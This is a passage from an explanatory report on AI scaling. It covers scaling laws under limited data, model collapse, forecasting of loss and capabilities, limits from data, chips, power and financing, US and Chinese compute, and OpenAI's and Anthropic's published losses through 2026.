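Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. By this formula, four epochs are equivalent to training on 3.7U fresh tokens, and sixteen epochs to about 10.5U. The equivalent never exceeds 16U, however many times the data is repeated. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, unlimited repetition would at best cut the data penalty from 0.16 to about 0.08.

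Too much repetition makes a model start to memorise its training text and get worse at predicting anything else. The formula leaves this out, and it badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that stronger regularisation (methods that discourage memorisation) could prevent the damage.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by giving models only 200 million tokens and as much compute as they could use. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then strengthened weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, using about 30 times the usual value for the largest models. Loss then fell steadily with size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. They did better still with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of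 separately trained models. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The best combination of these methods was as good as having 5.17 times the data.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run, but the team trained one small model to imitate it and kept 83% of the benefit. The main uncertainty is whether this holds at larger scale, because the experiments used 200 million tokens, one seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's data. The team predicts from its own curves that the benefit persists with more data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes newer laws that include the harm from overfitting, but warns that earlier recommendations were poor because they kept training settings fixed across model sizes. These experiments suggest that a shortage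 of text would slow pretraining gradually, with more compute making up for part of the missing data.

### Training on model output

Developers could also generate new text with existing models, but training on that text can degrade later models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on real data, a second model on the first one's output, and so on. The successive models lost information about the original data, beginning with its rarer features. Researchers call this model collapse.

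As a simple example of the mechanism, suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, draws the next 100 numbers from that curve, and so on. Each fit underestimates the variance by 1% on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 37% of the original. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the end of this process, in which the curve shrinks to a single point.

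The original set-up discards the earlier data in each round. When *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, collapse no longer occurred. In a variant from *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), each new model trains on the real data plus output from only the model before it. This also avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small.

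Other researchers are less reassured. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites theoretical work in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Some of this disagreement arises because the studies differ in whether they keep adding new human text and how much of the old data they keep.

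Most of these experiments also train on unselected output. Developers can instead keep only programs that pass their tests or proofs that a checker accepts, which adds information the generating model did not have. The collapse experiments are therefore a good reason to preserve human text and check synthetic text, but they are weak evidence that synthetic data cannot extend scaling.

### Reinforcement-learning curves

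Scaling experiments on post-training usually measure the share of problems a model solves. A chart OpenAI published in 2024 with its reasoning model o1, reproduced by Forethought, shows accuracy on a mathematics competition rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. Equal gains in accuracy therefore required multiplying compute by about the same factor.

A straight line cannot continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) instead fitted S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, and then level off. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). They predicted the later part of a single run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours from its early part.

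In the experiments, some changes in method, such as how the training averages its errors, mostly affected how fast a model approached its plateau, while others raised the plateau itself. A plateau in reinforcement learning can therefore be specific to one training method, and a developer who reaches one may do better by changing the method than by paying for more compute. The curves also describe a fixed base model and a fixed kind of problem, so they don't show what happens with better pretraining or harder problems.

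### Puzzles and long tasks

Other experiments keep the model fixed and make the problem harder. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Marcus, in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, presented the paper as devastating to the idea that such models reason reliably.

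A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected to the scoring. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the scoring counted them as model failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, the full list of moves could exceed the answer length limit. Models that failed to list every move could write a short program that generated them, though the reply reported only preliminary tests of this.

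Neither paper settles how well the models reason, because the number of moves grows so quickly as discs are added. Ten discs require 1,023 moves, and under the error formula from the mathematical arguments, a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right has a 36% chance of getting the whole list right. With 15 discs, which require 32,767 moves, the chance is close to zero. A small, steady error rate can therefore cause a sudden collapse in the score. The decline in written reasoning is harder to explain this way, and may reflect how developers had trained the models.

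Sinha and colleagues separated the two abilities more cleanly by giving models both the plan and the facts, so that the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Larger models correctly completed many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. On this evidence, scaling improves models' ability to carry out long tasks. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the exact puzzle sizes at which those models failed are out of date.

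### Predicting beyond the fitted range

The most encouraging recent test of a pretraining scaling law is Delphi, a family of models from the open research project Marin. The team fitted a law to small models and published its forecast before the largest run finished. That run trained a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using 10²³ operations. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026), the description of one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 1/300 of the run's compute.

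Other experiments show how much such a forecast depends on the formula. Chinchilla's law adds the penalties for size and data, so it assumes that the benefit of more data is the same for small and large models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found otherwise in 404 runs from an earlier study and 134 of their own. The law made its largest errors for models that were very big or very small for their data. They proposed raising the combined penalties to a power, k:

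L = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ

On the study's own three larger runs, the new formula cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On seven larger runs from the earlier study, it reduced the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. An error of 5% is significant because going from Chinchilla to a model with 100 times the compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 6%. The two formulas also imply different optimal numbers of tokens per weight, and the gap grows with compute, reaching a factor of 100 at the compute of leading models.

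Researchers who agree on the formula can still get very different forecasts from the same runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for sets of constants that fit four collections of real training runs at least as well as those the standard procedure returns. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold.

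This is compatible with Delphi's success. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, so forecasts of loss can look much better than forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss. Also, one accurate forecast does not mean that the data had ruled out the alternatives.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates, and that changing the training method or data can change the curve. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5,000 times that of the largest Delphi run, so the public experiments are far smaller than the training runs of leading companies. OpenAI's published losses extend the evidence, but they are the company's own record of its changing models, not a controlled series.

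If a large run disappoints, more experiments can help explain why. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) points out that a temporary bottleneck and a permanent floor can look the same over a short range. If longer training restores the old rate of improvement, the bottleneck was temporary. If a different design trained on the same data reaches a lower loss, the floor came from the first design. A floor in the data itself becomes likely only when several good designs level off at the same loss, and even then researchers need measurements over a long range.

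### From loss to useful ability

A company could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model could do. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and gives no credit for a partial answer. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time solves the task 11% of the time. At 90% per token it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Someone who sees only the task score could think that an ability had appeared suddenly, although the model had been improving steadily.

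Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities arise in this way. *The scaling hypothesis* explains that their argument makes the underlying improvement look smoother but does not show when a model will be good enough for a particular job. The note also points out that scaling laws measure loss on text similar to the training data, while users' problems may look quite different.

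Marin found the same pattern in Delphi. Below about 10²¹ operations, the models' scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to chance even as the probabilities they gave to correct answers rose smoothly. The team therefore predicts the probabilities from compute, then converts them into scores with a curve fitted to other developers' models. The conversion requires models that already succeed on some of the questions, so the method cannot forecast when a model will first manage a task that every existing model fails.

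## Estimates of data, chips, power and money

A scaling law predicts what a larger training run would achieve, but a developer still has to find the text, chips, electricity and money for it. Analysts have tried to estimate when each will run short. Their estimates suggest that training runs can keep growing at close to the historical rate until about 2030, and that cost is more likely than a shortage of text to slow them after that.

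### Finding the crossing date

Analysts compare how much of an input exists, or how much suppliers can make, with how much the largest training run uses and how fast that use is growing. If the stock S is fixed, and the largest run uses an amount D that grows by a factor of g each year, demand reaches the stock after

ln(S/D) / ln(g) years

Suppose the world has the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens of usable text and the largest training run uses 10 trillion. If the amount used grows 2.4-fold a year, the largest run will need the whole stock in 4.2 years. A stock ten times as large would last only another 2.6 years, so an estimate of the stock can be far off and still give roughly the right date. Errors in the growth rate can matter more. At 50% growth a year, the original stock would last about nine years.

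### Public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of this kind, with figures close to those in the example. It first projected that high-quality text, such as books and news articles, would run out before 2026. A 2024 revision covered all public human-written text and gave a median date of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

For the revision, they estimated that Google indexes about 250 billion web pages and that an average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text, at about 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then made two adjustments that nearly cancel out. They counted only 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text as good enough to train on, then multiplied that amount by three to five because developers can train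 on the same text several times.

Both adjustments drew on newer experiments by other researchers, which had found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than hand-picked collections and that repeating text a few times did little harm. A training run that used the whole adjusted stock at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to weights would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. Developers often train smaller models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run. If they used five times as many tokens per weight, the text would run out about a year earlier.

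The forecast period has begun, but outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because developers of leading closed models rarely disclose how much text they train on.

Developers can also look beyond public text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing all day could write 70 trillion words a year, but paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Training on private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would seriously compromise users' privacy.

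Images and video might add much more data, but nobody knows how much text an image is worth. Villalobos and colleagues thought the existing stock of images and video was too small to prevent a shortage. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that images, video and audio might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more. Epoch had earlier estimated that one image was worth between 2 and 290 text tokens. It is also unclear how much a model learns about reasoning or programming from video.

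Models can produce text in almost any quantity. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly writing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The experiments on model collapse suggest that developers need to check such text before they train on it, and both generating and checking it take compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that relying on good synthetic data would double the compute a training run needs, so developers would be short of chips instead of text.

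Reinforcement learning changes the estimate further, because the model generates most of its own training data by attempting problems. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to train its reasoning model R1, which generated trillions of tokens in response. For this kind of training, developers need hard tasks with answers that software can check, such as programming problems with tests. No one has estimated the stock of such tasks as carefully as the stock of web pages, and tasks without a reliable check may remain scarce.

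### Power, chips and latency

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four inputs would allow by the end of the decade. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, then the leading AI chip.

| Input | Estimated supply or constraint in 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
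| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts across linked US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images, video and repeats | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | The time each update takes to pass through the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be possible by 2030. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

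Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. All US data centres were drawing about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

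The bottlenecks for chips were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI calculated that the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get at most a fifth of the supply, global supply would have to be about 100 million.

Latency limits training speed, and adding chips does not remove this limit. Training adjusts the weights after each batch of text, and the next batch cannot start until the adjustment is finished. If a developer links data centres across the United States and they take 110 milliseconds to exchange each update, they can make about 240 million updates in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, this is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ operations. Delays between chips inside a data centre impose a similar limit, but it is far above any run developers are likely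 to attempt this decade.

The 2024 calculation assumed that training runs would become three times longer, which now looks doubtful. Epoch AI's 2025 report cited evidence that leading runs had settled at about two months, because developers who wait can use better chips and methods. If runs don't get longer, the 2024 calculation gives 17 gigawatts of power for the same amount of computation. The 2025 report projected a run half as large, at 10²⁹ operations, using about 10 gigawatts.

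Power supply has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's capacity alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects to have more than 10 in 2027. Most of that will serve users or run experiments, so a single 10-gigawatt training run would still be very hard to achieve.

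AI chip production has grown about as fast as Epoch AI forecast in 2024. Epoch AI expected the number of chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100% and each new chip to be faster, which together imply that new computing capacity would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing capacity equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total will pass 100 million in 2027.

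The power needed for a given run has gone up, the chip forecast has held, and synthetic data has made the limit on data less strict. Latency is still a distant concern. Nearly all these figures come from Epoch AI, where Villalobos also worked, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### How long the compute trend takes

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 10,000 times as large. If training compute grows fourfold a year, reaching that size from GPT-4 would take ln(10,000) / ln(4), or 6.6 years. At fivefold growth, it would take 5.7 years.

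| Growth in compute per year | Date, counting from GPT-4 (March 2023) | Date, counting from Grok 4 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | Late 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Fourfold | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
| 2.5-fold | 2033 | Early 2032 |
| Twofold | 2036 | 2034 |

The last column starts from the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which is 25 times the figure for GPT-4 and almost exactly on the trend of fourfold growth a year. If growth slowed to twofold a year after Grok 4, the larger run would arrive in 2034 instead of 2029.

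Growth in training compute seems likely to slow. In a 2025 podcast, researchers at Epoch AI discussed it falling from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold once training runs stopped getting longer. They still thought developers would reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Tripling Grok 4's compute every year for five years gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, but 2.5-fold growth gives only about 5 × 10²⁸.

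### Whether the money will last

The most serious argument for a slowdown is about spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Since then they have been able to grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output.

Companies cannot increase their compute faster than the world total for long. If two companies with a combined 20% share increase their compute fourfold a year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total does. To keep the total growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, even if computation keeps getting cheaper. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1%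 of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled each year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030.

The cost of a single project is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 report that the equipment for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that rate, a 10-gigawatt project would cost up to $500 billion.

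Investors will pay for this only if they expect enough revenue. In one version of the argument, compute growth will slow between about 2028 and 2030 unless an AI company is earning around a trillion dollars a year by then. In May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 21-fold to reach a trillion. Epoch AI's 2025 report found that AI companies' revenue had recently been tripling every year. At that rate Anthropic would reach a trillion in early 2029, or in late 2030 if its revenue only doubled each year. Meeting the condition would therefore be hard, but current growth does not rule it out.

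Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the same quarter. Beyond that point, they have to use savings or raise outside money.

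Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of that debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. The main part of the debt Broadcom protects pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected debt, which also ranks lower for repayment, pays 8.5%.

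Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The deal shows that lenders will fund tens of billions of dollars of equipment based on expected growth, at least when a larger company shares the risk. It is much weaker evidence that they would fund trillions. A year of disappointing revenue could also change the terms quickly.

### Why a ceiling slows growth instead of ending it

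If spending stopped growing, companies would still buy new chips every year. The total stock of compute would keep rising until purchases only replaced old chips, and each dollar would buy more computation as chips improved. Developers could also train one model after another in the same data centres. Epoch AI therefore expects a spending limit to slow progress but sees no reason for a "wall" in 2029.

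The publication Transformer described a small version of such a slowdown in 2025. OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year, according to Epoch AI analyst Josh You, and a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied around half of them for three months. This helps explain why OpenAI relied on post-training for GPT-5. Josh You did not expect a run of that size until 2027, so the shortage delayed larger runs while products continued to improve.

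Better algorithms ease all the limits at once, though how quickly is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold each year, with a 95% interval from 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold. At the central rate, if growth in physical compute halved from fourfold to twofold a year, effective compute would grow fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and a 10,000-fold gain would take 5.7 years instead of four. Even with no growth in physical compute, effective compute would grow about 16-fold in three years.

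Some of these improvements also let a model learn more from the same text, although nobody knows how many do. The calculation's main weakness is that it treats algorithmic progress and compute as independent. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a shortage of chips could slow that progress too.

### American and Chinese computing capacity

Global estimates don't show the large difference between countries. That difference matters for decisions about releasing powerful models because most of the leading open-weight models come from China, where developers have much less compute.

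Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, when Meta's planned Hyperion site would have 3.7 million. If both projects stay on schedule, the gap between the largest Chinese and American sites will widen.

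China's own chip production is even further behind. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computation per gigabyte of memory grows from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a lead in total computation of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

These ratios overstate the gap between American and Chinese AI developers, because Chinese companies also train on foreign chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that US exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Export controls therefore affect how large Chinese training runs can be.

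China's total compute is hard to measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds, but a chip's peak speed does not show how well it works in a large training run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

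A shortage of chips makes it harder for a company to serve users as well as to train models. Publishing a model's weights eases the first problem, because people who download the model pay for their own inference. A Chinese developer can therefore reach users around the world without enough chips to serve them all, but it still needs compute to train its next model.

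## The record of models from 2022 to 2026

The models developers have built are a more direct test of whether scaling was running out than estimates of chips and power. At OpenAI, pretraining barely improved between 2023 and late 2025, then improved quickly in 2026. The company's models became more capable throughout, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made up for the lack of better base models. Researchers still disagree about why progress sped up and how well benchmark scores reflect useful work.

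### Reports of a slowdown

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That December, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that leading developers had released smaller models in 2024 that did surprisingly well, but no larger ones that were dramatically better. Anthropic had promised both a small and a large version of Claude 3.5 by the end of the year, but released only the small one. In January 2025, Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", while governments were still writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to more advanced AI.

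OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It disappointed many users, partly because OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, two months earlier. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. On Anthropic's own version, the AECI, GPT-4o scored 127, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 was therefore a clear improvement on GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already achieved a bigger one with o1, without a better base model.

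### What OpenAI's losses show

Outsiders could only guess at the quality of these base models until November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published their losses. OpenAI measured them on part of its codebase that it had kept out of training. Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's losses in reply. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also compares both companies' losses with capability scores. A Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists many of the values.

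| OpenAI model | Released | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
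| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 | 48% | – |

The probabilities are geometric means, calculated from the losses.

METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable AI systems are, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 of the models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of about four to ten.

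The people who reported a slowdown in 2024 were right about pretraining at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although the two were released almost three years apart. But anyone who thought the slowdown was permanent was wrong.

The flat stretch is also poor evidence that the scaling formula failed. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss as GPT-4 because OpenAI was putting its effort elsewhere and completed few larger runs in those years. When it did train a much larger model, GPT-4.5, the loss fell.

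### Why the losses fell so quickly in 2026

Steady growth in compute cannot explain the sudden change. Under Chinchilla's exponents, fivefold annual growth in compute shrinks the reducible loss by about 21% a year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. A much faster fall would have to come from a jump in compute, better methods, or a measurement error.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw gives a more detailed version in *gw's Shortform* (2026) and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, fixed the problems, applied the accumulated research, and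 then used the compute it hadn't been able to use well before. About five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months, so there was enough time for another one.

The long-run average fits the view that OpenAI was catching up on a backlog in 2026. Between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice METR's slow rate and a quarter of its fast one. If this view is right, the fast rate should not last, because the backlog will run out.

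Toby Ord, the philosopher who criticised the economics of scaling, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may also distort the curve. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model would have a loss about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on the old tokenizer. In that case, the change made the stall in 2023 and 2024 look worse than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

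The choice of test text also affects the results. OpenAI says that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data it trained them on. The same test could overstate the ability of the 2026 models if OpenAI raised the share of code in their training data.

Results from other companies make it less likely that the fall in OpenAI's losses is purely an artefact. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far below GPT-4's. Anthropic's losses, measured on different text, also fell, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for each of three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025, and then to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

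Anthropic's losses probably fell faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports that METR reached this view in an update to its analysis. Losses fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to Anthropic's best internal model in November, which had a loss of 0.225. The second figure probably overstates the change, because it compares a released model with one not yet released. METR suggests that OpenAI's change looks sharper partly because its losses had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

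The third explanation is that AI now speeds up its own development. OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, but by its own account this was a minor cause of the 2026 fall. The catch-up explanation fits the OpenAI data best so far. The losses of the next few models will be a better test, because gains from automated research would continue after a backlog ran out.

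### Better models without larger runs

Kaplan's post is evidence that capability depends on more than the size of a training run. According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These include models that were the most capable in the world on release. That figure is only five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

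Compute still matters, because Anthropic uses a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But developers no longer make progress mainly by enlarging a single training run, so an estimate of the largest possible run in 2030 is less useful for predicting the best possible model.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what later training adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan regards loss as a lower bound on capability, not an upper one.

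### Why other indices show no such break

OpenAI's base models may have improved seven times as fast in 2026, but METR found no similar change in benchmark scores on either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers proposed on 5 December 2026. They think benchmark scores depend both on how well the base model predicts text and on how well the finished model uses many output tokens, for example to plan, check and correct its work. OpenAI mostly improved the use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025 and text prediction in 2026. Benchmark scores could therefore have risen steadily even though each ability improved in bursts.

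The table of OpenAI models supports the first half of this explanation. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. The second half is less certain, because nobody has measured the two abilities separately in the 2026 models, and METR describes the note as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports. If the explanation is right, a slowdown in one kind of training does not imply a slowdown in AI, but it would still be wrong to multiply recent progress by seven.

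### Capability indices and time horizons

Growth in the best ECI score sped up earlier. Epoch AI found that it was about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. To identify the pattern, it fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of its four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

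The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may have been slower.

One of the three is METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve for each model:

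P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is 50%. β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a tenth as long as h.

Understanding AI gives time horizons of 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These estimates are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

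METR (2026) examined the causes in March. It had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a strong model had few chances to fail and small choices in the analysis had large effects. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on these easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the horizon to about seven hours.

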